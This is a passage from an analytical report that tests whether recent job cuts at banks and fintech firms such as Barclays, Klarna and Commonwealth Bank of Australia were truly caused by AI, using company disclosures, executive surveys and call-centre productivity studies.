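Little of the saving will show up as lower costs. According to Prokerala, Barclays expects total costs of about £18.5 billion in 2026 and £18.4 billion in 2027, a fall of £100 million. Higher costs elsewhere must therefore offset up to £1 billion of the gross savings. Pay and price rises of 3% would account for about £550 million of that. Some of the rest is meant for investment, as the results document describes the staff reductions as "creating capacity for further investment in the business".

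That comes close to describing job cuts made to fund AI. But "investment in the business" could also mean new bankers, refurbished branches or a bigger credit card operation. Barclays has not said how much of the money will go to AI, so funding AI is a plausible reason for some of the 5,000 job cuts, but the number can't be estimated.

Barclays' restructuring charges suggest it is paying many people to leave. It booked £201 million in the third quarter, up from £93 million a year earlier, and planned about £300 million more in the fourth. It would not need to spend that much if it only stopped replacing leavers. If 8% of staff leave in an ordinary year, Barclays would lose about 3,700 people in six months without dismissing anyone, nearly the 4,000 it wanted to remove, but the people who resign are probably not the ones whose jobs it wants to close. The charges for the two quarters come to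 about £125,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, so they probably also cover things other than severance.

Barclays was under pressure to cut costs before its third-quarter results. It was in the last quarter of a three-year plan set out in February 2024, and it had a further target of saving over £2 billion between 2026 and 2028. Its cost-to-income ratio had improved only from 63% to 62% in a year. Poor results may have added some urgency, but they are a weak explanation for the cuts. Third-quarter profit rose 12% to £2.3 billion but missed forecasts, because income from trading bonds and related products fell 19%. The bank had already removed 1,000 people by then, and large redundancy programmes take months to prepare.

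### The 5,000 jobs Barclays cut in 2023

Barclays had cut the same number of jobs three years earlier. American Banker's *Barclays head count fell by 5,000 last year in cost-cutting push* quotes the bank as saying it had cut about 5,000 jobs worldwide in 2023 through redundancy and attrition. Most were in support functions. The bank attributed the cuts to fewer layers of management and better "technology and automation capabilities".

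FinTech Futures' *Barclays’ bid to cut costs saw 5,000 jobs axed in 2023* reports that Barclays Execution Services, which runs the group's internal operations and technology, and the office of the chief operating officer at Barclays UK lost the most people. Banks were only starting to experiment with large language models that year, so generative AI could have done very little of the departed employees' work. The cut matches that of 2026 in size, departments and much of the explanation.

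The comparison shows that Barclays can cut 5,000 support jobs in a year without generative AI, but it is less certain that it would have done so again in 2026. It had more reason to cut in 2023, because third-quarter profit had dropped 16%. A bank that has already made the easier savings, such as removing management layers, may also need new tools to cut as many jobs again. In that case, AI could matter a great deal in 2026 even though the total looks the same.

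Barclays does not seem to have stayed smaller after its first round of cuts. It had 83,928 employees on average in 2022 and about 93,000 at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 5,000 cuts from the first figure leaves about 79,000, so the bank apparently added about 14,000 people in two years. About 2,800 came with Tesco's banking business, which Barclays bought in November 2024. Staff may also have been counted differently in the two figures, which could explain much of the gap. Even so, announcing 5,000 cuts does not necessarily make a bank 5,000 people smaller. If it does this time, Barclays should have close to 88,000 employees at the end of 2026.

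Relocation may account for some of the 2026 cuts. Barclays employs more than 30,000 people in India, about a third of its workforce. People Matters' *Barclays to move marketing work from London to India*, based on a Telegraph story, describes a plan that put up to 50 London jobs at risk and closed a team of about 20 writers. A larger team in India, using AI writing tools, would take over the work at lower total cost.

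Barclays planned to employ more writers after moving the work to India, which suggests that AI was not replacing them. The saving comes from lower wages, although AI may have made the move easier by helping new staff produce copy for a British audience. The 50 jobs are a small fraction of the 5,000, and Barclays has not said whether it counts them in that total. But similar moves in software development or operations, where its Indian offices are large, could involve thousands of jobs.

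### Sorting the Barclays cuts

The table sorts what Barclays disclosed by the four routes from AI to a job cut.

| Part of the programme | What Barclays disclosed | Most likely route | Figure needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Fewer needed because AI makes staff more productive | Substitution, perhaps partly anticipatory | Developers and software output, before and after |
| Other support staff | Included in the 60% of actions | Mixed; resembles the 2023 cuts | Jobs by department and by country |
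| Call centres | Calls down 10% in a year | Substitution by technology, some of it AI | Agents employed, and calls that AI handled |
| Branches | Staff per branch down about 10% | Ordinary cost-cutting | Customer visits per branch |
| Savings as a whole | "Capacity for further investment" | Funding, if the money goes on AI | Spending on AI |

The case that AI replaces workers is strongest for developers, but it depends on how much software the bank wants. If AI lets each developer produce 10% more, Barclays can write the same amount of software with 9% fewer people, or keep everyone and write 10% more. Cross's remark shows that it chose at least some reduction in developers. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot found that adopters mostly adjusted by hiring less, so cutting existing staff would go further than the typical firm in their sample did.

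The call-centre figure is the most useful one Barclays published, because it measures work rather than jobs. If a hypothetical centre with 1,000 agents receives 10% fewer calls, and each call takes 5% less time, it needs 855 agents (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.95) to answer as quickly as before. In this example, technology has removed 145 jobs' worth of work. But "customer-facing technology" includes the bank's phone app and website as well as chatbots, and banks were moving customers from calls to apps and websites long before they had language models. Customers may also have had fewer reasons to call.

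None of the disclosures clearly shows cost-cutting relabelled as AI. The branch reductions come closest, because Cross did not attribute them to AI, but they may be included in a total that newspapers reported under an AI headline.

### Standard Chartered, NatWest and HSBC

There is less to check in Standard Chartered's plan to remove more than 7,000 corporate-function jobs, because it runs until 2030. Mawson dates the announcement to May 2026, whereas Cameron, writing in late October, puts it only a month before Barclays's announcement. May is more likely, because Mawson lists it in a dated sequence, before a plan that the cigarette maker British American Tobacco published in June.

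Bill Winters's remark about replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment capital made the plan notorious. He later apologised for the phrase, but the target stayed in place. Though offensive, the phrase expressed an economic claim that a vaguer announcement would have hidden, namely that the bank could get the same work done more cheaply by spending on machines instead of people. Anyone can check that claim in time by seeing whether the work still gets done.

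It will be difficult before 2030 to tell how many of the bank's job cuts are due to AI. The bank plans to cut more than 7,000 jobs, or more than 15% of its support staff, which implies a support staff of roughly 47,000. About 8% leave in an ordinary year, creating about 3,800 vacancies, so the bank could meet its target over four years by not filling just under half of them. The total would be the same whether AI, relocation or hiring restraint accounted for the unfilled posts. The cuts are best labelled anticipatory, since most of the jobs will go after the AI tools arrive, if they arrive.

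The NatWest job cuts reported in a story about AI include the effect of an ordinary business sale. The bank cut 1,000 jobs in the third quarter of 2026 and 1,400 over the year to that point. Norman's November article includes these in an account of the start of an AI "squeeze" on bank jobs, but also reports that about a quarter of the cuts came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy business. Those roughly 350 people changed employer rather than losing their work to software. The figures also exclude staff who joined NatWest when it took over the wealth manager Evelyn Partners, so they do not show whether the group as a whole shrank.

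HSBC's reported cuts fall on the front office, which most accounts of bank automation treat as safer. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that HSBC would cut roughly half of the management and specialist positions in its UK wealth division and 70% of its financial advisers. Bloomberg's sources described the cuts as part of a push to use AI to serve affluent clients more efficiently. Maple took the spread of cuts into specialist work as a sign that seniority protects workers less than people assume.

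The numbers come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, which is too recent for anyone to say whether clients get comparable service from fewer advisers. New rules could also explain the cut. Since April 2026, British rules have allowed authorised firms to suggest investments to groups of similar customers without giving each of them full personal advice, which takes a qualified adviser's time. A bank might need fewer advisers under those rules even with modest software. British banks have also cut back on advice before, as when Barclays closed its branch-based advice arm in 2011, putting about 1,000 jobs at risk. Still, a 70% cut is so deep that HSBC would need some cheaper way to look after the clients, and AI is a credible candidate.

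The head of AI at BMO, a Canadian bank, has called AI layoffs "lazy". Suppose an HSBC adviser looks after 100 clients and AI removes a fifth of the work on each. The bank can then give each adviser 125 clients, keep 100 clients per adviser and offer more to each, or dismiss a fifth of the advisers. Dismissal is lazy if the bank could find more clients, because it gives up income it could have earned with people it already employs. If there are no more clients, keeping everyone raises costs. So the objection is strong for wealth advice and software, where demand can grow, and weaker for regulatory reporting, where regulators don't want more reports. An AI chief also has a reason to speak against layoffs, because staff who fear for their jobs make poor users of new tools.

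### Block and Allstate

Block cut a much larger share of its staff than any bank, and did so much faster. In February 2026 it cut about 4,000 people, close to 40%, leaving just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey said the business was strong and that AI tools had changed how a company could run.

Block's layoffs may also reflect earlier over-hiring. The company had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and about 13,000 at the end of 2023. Dorsey capped headcount at 12,000 in late 2023, well before he attributed job cuts to AI. Even after the 2026 layoffs, Block employed over 50% more people than before the pandemic. Asked about this on X, Dorsey conceded that the company had over-hired but said it had corrected the mistake in 2024.

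Both accounts could be true. A firm with too many people and useful new tools would cut deeply, and outsiders would struggle to tell how many of the cuts were due to each. But substitution cannot easily explain why the cuts were so sudden, because tools take over work gradually, as staff learn to use them and managers rebuild processes around them. A company that removes two-fifths of its people at once is either making overdue savings or acting on a forecast, and Dorsey spoke of where companies would be within a year. The best explanation seems to be that the company cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do, and that some of the cuts were corrections of old over-hiring relabelled as AI cuts.

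Block's shares jumped by more than 20% after the announcement, which came on the same day as its quarterly results. Investors did not need to believe the AI story to buy the shares, although commentators took the jump as an endorsement of it. If each post cost $250,000 a year, cutting 4,000 would save $1 billion annually. A lasting saving of that size is worth several billion dollars to shareholders whether AI or over-hiring made it possible. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether Block's products and service held up with 6,000 people.

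Allstate, a large US home and car insurer, is the main insurance case, but its job cuts came in November 2026, so it is too recent to judge. If Challenger counted them in that month's total of 5,711 for insurers, Allstate announced cuts of at most about a tenth of its roughly 55,000 employees.

Automation's effect on jobs should eventually be easier to check at insurers than at banks, because a claim is a countable unit of work with an opening date, a closing date and a cost. If Allstate settles as many claims as before with fewer staff, without taking longer or causing more disputes, that would be good evidence that automation has replaced workers. But the number of claims varies greatly with the weather, so after a quiet storm season an insurer could keep up with fewer staff even if automation had replaced no one. The comparison would have to use claims settled per employee over several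 years.

### Rehiring as a test

If a firm says it cut jobs because AI had taken over the work, but then hires the people back or hires others to do the same work, its claim was wrong or at least exaggerated. Rehiring is stronger evidence than an executive's explanation because it costs money and embarrasses the firm.

Rehiring can count against a claim that AI replaced staff, but its absence cannot confirm the claim. An overstaffed bank can dismiss 1,000 people, blame AI and never need them back, because there was no work for them. A firm that cuts jobs because it expects AI to take over the work will rehire if that forecast is wrong. When a firm cuts jobs to free up money, the work remains, so it has to rehire, send the work to a supplier or let service get worse.

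Forrester's forecast of quiet reversals is also almost impossible to confirm, because a bank can refill posts months later under new job titles, in a cheaper country or through a contractor without saying so publicly. The known reversals are the ones that a union exposed or a chief executive chose to discuss, and there are probably others.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

CBA announced 45 customer service job cuts in July 2025, saying that its automated voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and let the affected staff choose whether to stay in their jobs, move to another post or leave.

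Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was correct, it was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. An agent who takes 40 calls a day handles 200 in a five-day week, so 2,000 calls are the work of about ten people. Cutting 45 jobs would match the drop in calls only if each agent took about nine calls a day.

The union's account of rising calls does not require the system to have failed. The work left for staff depends on two things:

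calls for staff = total calls × (1 − share that the system handles)

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a week and a voice system handles 2% of them, leaving 98,000 for staff. If total calls then grow by 5%, staff take 102,900, more than before the system was introduced. The bank needs more people even though the system works as its supplier promised. CBA may have made this kind of mistake, counting the calls the system handled and overlooking how many were still coming in.

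In the example, staff would be taking 105,000 calls without the system, so AI has reduced the need for agents by about ten people even as the bank hires. A reversal shows that the announced cut was unjustified, but AI may still have reduced the number of staff the bank needs.

CBA continued to pursue AI, announcing a partnership with OpenAI in the same month as the reversal. The episode involved only 45 jobs. It came to light because Australian bank staff have a union with access to a tribunal and could say from their own shifts how busy the phones were. Staff at most US banks have neither a union nor access to a tribunal, so a similar error there would more likely lead to longer waiting times than to a public apology.

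### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim in finance that AI was doing work in place of people. In February 2024 it said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were resolving their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

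The figure of 700 was an estimate of how many agents would have been needed to handle the same chats, but many later accounts reported it as the number of people Klarna had dismissed and replaced. Klarna did lay off about 700 people, a tenth of its staff, but in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Klarna's 700-agent estimate depends on a generous view of how agents work. If each agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents have 6.7 million minutes, or just under 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. But Klarna put the human time at 11 minutes per chat. The two figures agree only if an agent handles nearly four chats at once, or if many of the chats were simple enough to take far less time than average. Some chats probably would never have reached an agent, because an assistant that replies instantly at any hour attracts questions that customers would otherwise have dropped or answered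 themselves.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents again, starting with a small trial in which they worked remotely and chose their hours. It wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Service quality was poor on some enquiries. Klarna's first-month measures, such as speed and repeat contacts, had not shown this, because a customer who gives up after a useless answer looks much the same in those figures as one whose problem is solved. The assistant kept handling the simple enquiries. In November 2025 Klarna said that it was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the company returned to human agents, and had saved $60 million. The return to human agents therefore narrowed the claim but did not overturn it.

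Klarna comes closer than the other firms here to publishing workloads before and after, but it did not say how many chats human agents handled in each period, which would settle the matter. It did say that the number of agents supplied by outside contractors had fallen from about 3,000 to 2,000 by mid-2024. That drop of 1,000 exceeds the 700 it credited to the assistant, so by Klarna's own figures something else removed some of the jobs.

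Those agents were never on Klarna's payroll. The company's own headcount fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900 in the autumn of 2025, mostly because it stopped hiring as people left. The best-documented case of AI replacing workers in finance therefore happened almost entirely outside the headcount that investors watch, which included neither the agents who went nor those who came back.

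## What executives say in surveys

Few finance firms have disclosed as much about their workloads as Klarna, and most have no union that can dispute their claims before a tribunal. Economists and consultants have therefore surveyed executives privately about AI and jobs, and published only the combined answers.

An executive has less reason to shape a survey answer than a press release, because investors, staff and senators will not see it. Every firm also answers the same question, including firms that shrank by hiring less and never announced anything. But executives may not know the answer, since they have to guess how many people the firm would employ without AI. Small differences in the question's wording also affect the answers.

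### Nearly 6,000 firms in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, published the study in February. Central banks run the US, UK and German panels. The US and UK panels do not pay respondents, and recruiters telephone them to confirm their job and company.

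Executives reported how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had changed the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and what they expected over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

Although 69% of firms used AI, more than 90% reported no effect on their employment so far. The abstract of the February version gave a figure of over 80%. On average, executives thought AI had reduced employment by 0.14% in the UK and 0.09% in the US, and had raised it slightly in Germany and Australia.

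They expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. About 26% thought it would reduce their staff, while 63% expected no effect. On average, they expected AI to reduce staff by 0.7% across the four countries, 1.2% in the US and 1.4% in the UK. Early in 2025, UK executives had expected a fall of only 0.8%. Some of the UK firms that expected a fall were asked a follow-up question, and their answers suggested that about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. Little of that would appear in layoff notices or in Challenger's tally.

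Finance and insurance firms were among the heaviest users of AI in the UK. Yotzov and colleagues do not discuss how AI affected employment at these firms, but their figures for other industries give a range. So far, the effects on UK employment ranged from a fall of 0.4% in transport and in hotels and restaurants to a rise of 0.1% in construction, so finance lies somewhere between. Executives expected the largest falls in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%), so finance firms expected to lose no more than 1.8%. At a bank with 93,000 staff, the size of Barclays, that is at most 1,700 jobs in three years, about a third of what Barclays planned to cut in 2026 alone.

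Barclays may not be typical. Larger firms expected bigger reductions, and the bank announced its cuts in October 2026, nine months after the survey ended, by which time AI tools were much better. Still, it is hard to believe that AI caused all 5,000 cuts when British finance executives had privately expected such small reductions the previous winter.

Executives' forecasts of ordinary employment growth have been informative but too extreme. In one of the national panels, a firm that expected growth ten percentage points higher than another's typically ended up 4.7 points higher. Their predictions about AI have no track record yet. About 3,000 US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% on average. Employees know less than executives about next year's budget, though they may know more about how useful the tools are.

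### What finance chiefs expect in finance

A smaller US study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), does give a figure for finance. It uses nearly 750 responses to the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The respondents were chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior finance executives, most of whom answered in November and December 2025. They estimated how their firm's use of AI had affected total employment over the past 12 months and would affect it over the next 12.

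Surveyed executives reported that AI had essentially no effect on employment in 2025. For 2026, they expected it to reduce employment across the economy by a little under 0.4%, and they expected finance to lose a larger share of its staff than any other sector.

| Sector | Expected change in 2026 due to AI | 95% confidence interval | Implied jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | −1.2% | −1.6% to −0.8% | −111,000 |
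| High-skill services | −0.5% | −0.8% to −0.2% | −272,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.3% | −0.6% to 0.0% | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services | −0.1% | −0.4% to +0.2% | −62,000 |

The study's percentage for finance is more reliable than its number of jobs. If 111,000 jobs are 1.2% of the total, the sector employs about 9.2 million people, roughly the size of the official US category of financial activities. That category includes real estate, but the study counts real estate firms under high-skill services. Finance and insurance alone employ about 6.7 million people, and 1.2% of that is about 80,000.

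If the six largest US banks were typical, AI would remove about 13,000 of their jobs in 2026. They lost more than 5,000 jobs for all reasons in the first quarter, so the size of the forecast is plausible, although most of those losses came from Wells Fargo's long-running decline.

Both surveys convert ranges of answers into single numbers, which can badly distort small effects. Brian Moynihan credited AI with helping to remove 1,000 jobs at Bank of America, or 0.5% of its staff. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the smallest reduction a CFO could choose was 1% to 5%, so the accurate answer for that quarter would have been "little to no change", which they count as zero. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the same cut would be a small fall, which they count as 2.5%, five times the true size.

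The CFOs also described in their own words which roles AI was replacing or enhancing. Half wrote that AI would replace no roles at their firm, and 44% described some replacement. Finance and insurance firms mentioned replacement 1.1 times for every mention of enhancement, while firms in most industries mentioned enhancement more often. Across all industries, office and administrative work had the highest ratio of replacement to enhancement mentions, at 2.0, which fits the concentration of announced bank cuts in support functions.

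Firms rated more efficient production as a more important reason for investing in AI than cutting labour costs, at 2.9 against 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Large firms rated cutting labour costs at 2.3, and the May 2026 revision of the study, with 734 respondents, found larger expected job losses at larger firms.

CFOs seem to overrate what AI has already done for them. They estimated that it raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their separate answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably arrive later. John Graham, the Duke professor who directs the survey, described the gains as more of a wish than a realised fact, according to Fortune. They calculate the implied gain as follows:

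implied productivity gain = revenue change due to AI − employment change due to AI

If a bank cut 1.2% of its staff in anticipation of AI and its revenue held steady, its productivity would rise by about 1.2% before AI had done any of the work. Finance firms' expectations for 2026 implied a productivity gain of more than 2%, and part of that gain comes from the job cuts they expected to make.

### The 60% and the 2%

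Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries and reported the results in Harvard Business Review. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* summarizes the main answers.

| What the executives reported | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Low-to-moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
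| Large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large headcount cuts because of AI in actual use | 2% |

The first two rows add up to the well-known 60%. The 2% is a share of organisations, as Tom's Hardware and the institute's press release both make clear, though people often misquote it as the share of layoffs that AI caused. These two shares can differ enormously. In a sample of this size, 2% is about 20 organisations and 60% is about 600. If each of the 20 had cut 3,000 jobs and each of the 600 had cut 100, the 2% would account for half of the jobs lost.

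The 2% also excludes smaller cuts made because of AI already in use. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the full report as calling anticipatory reductions "thirty times" as numerous as those from actual implementation. That ratio divides 60% by 2%, so it compares anticipatory cuts of any size with only the large cuts from actual implementation. For large cuts alone, the ratio is 21% to 2%, or about ten to one. The report also describes the 60% as "actual or planned" reductions, so some of those organisations had not yet cut anyone.

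The press release, which HRTech Cube's *Study* reproduces, puts the share of organisations that have "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI at nearly 90%. That appears to be the sum of the 60% and the 29%, so it mixes headcount cuts with slower hiring.

The four answers add up to 91%, which suggests that each executive chose only one. If so, a firm that had automated a few jobs and cut many more in expectation of AI would count only as anticipatory. The remaining 9% would have to include every organisation that had made no change, or only small cuts due to AI already in use.

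That finding is very hard to reconcile with the central-bank panels, which questioned executives the same winter. If both surveys described the same population, at least half of all firms would have made or planned cuts in anticipation of AI while also reporting that AI had not affected their employment.

The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. An executive who cut staff because of tools the firm had not yet adopted could truthfully answer that "adoption" had changed nothing, and a planned cut would not count as a past effect. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. Yotzov and colleagues aimed to represent whole economies, while Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed top executives, perhaps at larger firms with more interest in AI. The institute also partners with Scaled Agile, which sells management training, and one of the institute's main findings is that organisations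 that train people in AI get more value from it.

Cuts seem more common at big firms. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 80% of the companies reported workforce reductions (Angelo, 2026). Gartner found no link between the cuts and higher returns, which would make sense if firms had cut jobs before the technology was ready or for unrelated reasons.

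Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is good evidence that many large organisations cut or plan to cut staff before AI can do the work, but it doesn't reliably show that 60% of employers do so. The press release gives no figure for finance.

### Polls of hiring managers

The claim that most firms talk up AI for appearance's sake rests on a December 2025 Resume.org poll, in which 59% of managers admitted to it. According to People Managing People, they said they did so because AI "plays better with stakeholders", who can be staff and customers as well as investors.

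Hiring managers are not well placed to explain job cuts. In a large bank, few of them help write the announcements, and fewer still know why the board approved the cuts. Some respondents may not even be managers. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents by one estimate. Polls that companies commission for publicity usually rely on panels of that kind, and a site that sells help to jobseekers benefits from a startling result. The question also suggested a cynical motive to respondents, which made it easier for them to agree.

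Resume.org's results vary widely. *The Great Turnover* (2026) summarises a poll of the same size in which six in ten companies expected layoffs in 2026, and 17% gave AI or automation as the main reason. If that 17% is a share of the companies expecting layoffs, about 10% of all companies planned layoffs mainly because of AI. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) cites another Resume.org poll, from February 2026, in which 51% of business leaders expected their company to lay off workers that year specifically because of AI. Different wording may account for part of the gap, but a fivefold difference is a reason not to rely on either number. In the central-bank panels, only 26% of executives expected AI to reduce their staff at all, even over three years.

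In *The Great Turnover*, only 9% of managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and another 45% saw little or no effect. These answers are more believable than the paper's more dramatic ones because they fit the better surveys.

### Expectations that ran ahead of events

So far, executives have expected more AI-related job cuts than they have made. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a larger share of respondents than in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount over the coming year, but the reductions they reported for the past year fell well short of earlier expectations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI data, shows a similar pattern, with expected reductions exceeding observed ones in nearly every business function.

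AI-driven job cuts may only be delayed, since firms take time to rebuild work around new tools. According to Tom's Hardware, the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and the consultancy Mercer found that 99% of chief executives expected some AI-driven headcount cuts within two years. That 99% could include chief executives who expect to lose only one small team. But a firm that is already cutting staff while still running pilots is cutting in anticipation of AI's effects.

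Some firms have had to reverse AI-attributed cuts. HCAMag reports research by Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, on employers that had laid people off because of AI. Nearly a third had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. Careerminds also advises employers on how to handle layoffs, so it benefits if they believe that hasty ones fail, but its findings are consistent with the reversals at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Klarna.

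### Two forecasts of 200,000 lost bank jobs

In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that banks worldwide would cut as many as 200,000 jobs in three to five years because of AI. The forecast drew on a survey of banks' chief information and technology officers, who on average expected their workforce to shrink by a net 3%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Job Losses May Top 200,000 as AI Replaces Roles* (2025). eWeek's *AI Expected to Replace More Than 200,000 Wall Street Jobs* (2025) reports that the survey had 93 respondents and that nearly a quarter of them expected a larger fall. Capital Brief's *AI forecast to cut 200,000 bank jobs, lift profits* gives that larger fall as between 5% and 10%.

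The forecast appears to be the average answer, 3%, multiplied by the number of people the banks employ, which would have to be about 6.7 million. Technology chiefs know what the software can do, but they rarely decide how many people the bank employs, and they need AI projects to justify their budgets. A 3% cut is also modest, since it amounts to 0.6% to 1% of staff a year, when perhaps 8% leave anyway.

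Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that AI would add about $180 billion to banks' pretax profits by 2027. If each job costs $150,000, cutting 200,000 jobs would save $30 billion, only a sixth of that.

For the six largest US banks, the forecast 3% cut would mean about 33,000 jobs. They lost roughly 15,600, almost half of that, in the five quarters from the start of 2025 to the end of March 2026. That looks faster than forecast, but only because of Wells Fargo, which was already shrinking and lost about 16,500 jobs. The other five banks together added about 900.

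Around the turn of 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast that European banks would shed more than 200,000 jobs by 2030, about 10% of the staff at 35 large lenders, the Financial Times reported. They based this on their own judgement of how much banks could save through AI and branch closures, not on a survey. The headline number matches Bloomberg Intelligence's, but the pace, about 2% of staff a year, is at least twice as fast.

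Plans at several European banks are consistent with that pace. Barclays aims to cut 5% of its staff in 2026, and Nordea also planned a 5% cut. Announced cuts do not always shrink a workforce, though. Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, and its workforce then grew. The forecast includes branch closures, which have been removing jobs for years, so it could come true even if AI causes few of the cuts.

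### Cuts that the surveys miss

The better surveys consistently show that, through the end of 2025, AI's effects on staffing were mostly expected rather than realized. Anticipatory cuts and slower hiring are therefore more plausible explanations than AI replacing workers for most of what banks had done by then. The surveys are less useful for 2026 because executives answered them before Barclays, Block and Standard Chartered announced their cuts.

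None of the main surveys has a separate answer for job cuts made to pay for AI. A CFO who dismissed 500 people to pay for AI systems might report that the firm's "use of AI" had reduced employment, or might attribute the cuts to the budget and report no effect. The results therefore combine an unknown number of these cuts with other job cuts.

Executives also count only their own employees. Klarna's outside contractors supplied about 1,000 fewer customer service agents by mid-2024, but an accurate answer about "the number of employees in your business" would not have included that reduction. The same would be true if a bank replaced a supplier's call centre with a chatbot.

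The largest banks also have little influence on the finance estimate. Baslandze and colleagues weight firms by size but cap the weight at the 95th percentile. Only a tenth of the firms had more than 1,800 employees, so a bank with 200,000 counts no more than a far smaller company. Because large firms expected deeper cuts, the 1.2% for finance may be too low for the banks whose announcements make the news.

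## What AI tools do in finance work, and how much labour they save

Executives reported in late 2025 that AI had hardly changed how many people they employed. A more direct way to test a bank's claim that AI caused its job cuts is to check whether its tools save enough labour to account for them. The most reliable estimates come from randomised trials and staggered rollouts, which compare staff who have a tool with similar staff who do not have it yet. Researchers have run few of these studies inside banks, and most tested tools well behind those on sale in late 2026.

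### Customer calls

Generative AI can answer customers' questions directly, or it can help a human agent by finding the relevant product terms and suggesting a reply. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how it can also summarise a conversation before passing the customer to staff. People still take the calls the system cannot resolve and usually decide disputed cases.

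The best measurement from finance comes from *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025). A financial services company introduced a tool that analysed call-centre agents' performance and gave feedback to guide their training, but did not answer calls itself. Teams received it at different times, and incoming calls went to agents at random, so no group had easier customers. The training cut the time agents spent on each call by 10%. The effect was larger for newer staff, who spent less time putting clients on hold.

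Studies in other industries found gains of a similar size. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) followed about 5,000 support agents at a software firm where an AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, put the productivity gain from the assistant at 15%. In a randomised trial at the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found shorter chats and higher customer ratings. But the best agents, who handled several chats at once, replied more slowly with the tool, and more of their customers soon came back with the same problem. A bank that kept only its best agents might therefore save less labour than the average across all agents.

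Banks' own figures tend to be larger and harder to interpret. KeyBank's chief executive, Christopher Gorman, said that AI had cut call-centre costs by 97%, with an AI-handled call costing about 35 cents against $9 for a human agent, according to EMARKETER's *Banks highlight savings from AI in latest earnings*. The 97% seems to be the saving on each call AI handles, since 35 cents is about 4% of $9. If AI took 30 of every 100 calls, the bill for all 100 would fall from $900 to about $640, or 29%. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the easy calls that AI takes would have cost less than the average $9 with a human agent.

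At the Spanish bank BBVA, staff in the Italian and German contact centres built AI assistants that cut handling time by over 15%, according to Renascence's *BBVA Contact Centre AI Agents Cut Handling Time by 15%* (2026). This figure is easier to believe because it is close to the trial results. Barclays' 10% drop in call-centre volumes is a different measure because it counts calls rather than the time spent on each.

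Renascence's *Bank of America Deploys Generative AI to 18,000 Contact Centre Agents* (2026) reported in August that the bank had given AI assistance to 18,000 agents. If agents spend 80% of their time on calls and the tool shortens each call by 10%, it would free the time of about 1,440 agents. That is more than the 1,073 jobs the bank lost in the first quarter of 2026, although news of the rollout came several months after those cuts.

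AI can also reduce the number of call-centre agents a bank needs without doing any of their work. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a financial firm with 20,000 agents that freed 5% to 10% of capacity by using AI to match shifts to the flow of calls. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so this is probably one of the better results.

Outbound calls are harder to automate. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied debt collection at a Chinese online lender. The lender took a random sample of newly overdue debts and had AI call half of the borrowers for the first five days, while people called the other half. By day five, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had. Human callers then took over all the AI's cases, and the gap narrowed to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next 11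 months. Borrowers were less likely to promise repayment to an AI than to a person, and less likely to keep the promises they made to it.

When only wages were counted, AI callers were less cost-effective than human callers, except on small debts, where they matched them. The AI callers date from around 2021. Current voice systems hold much better conversations and might close part of the gap, but not the part that comes from borrowers feeling less bound by a promise to a machine.

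### Document and identity checks

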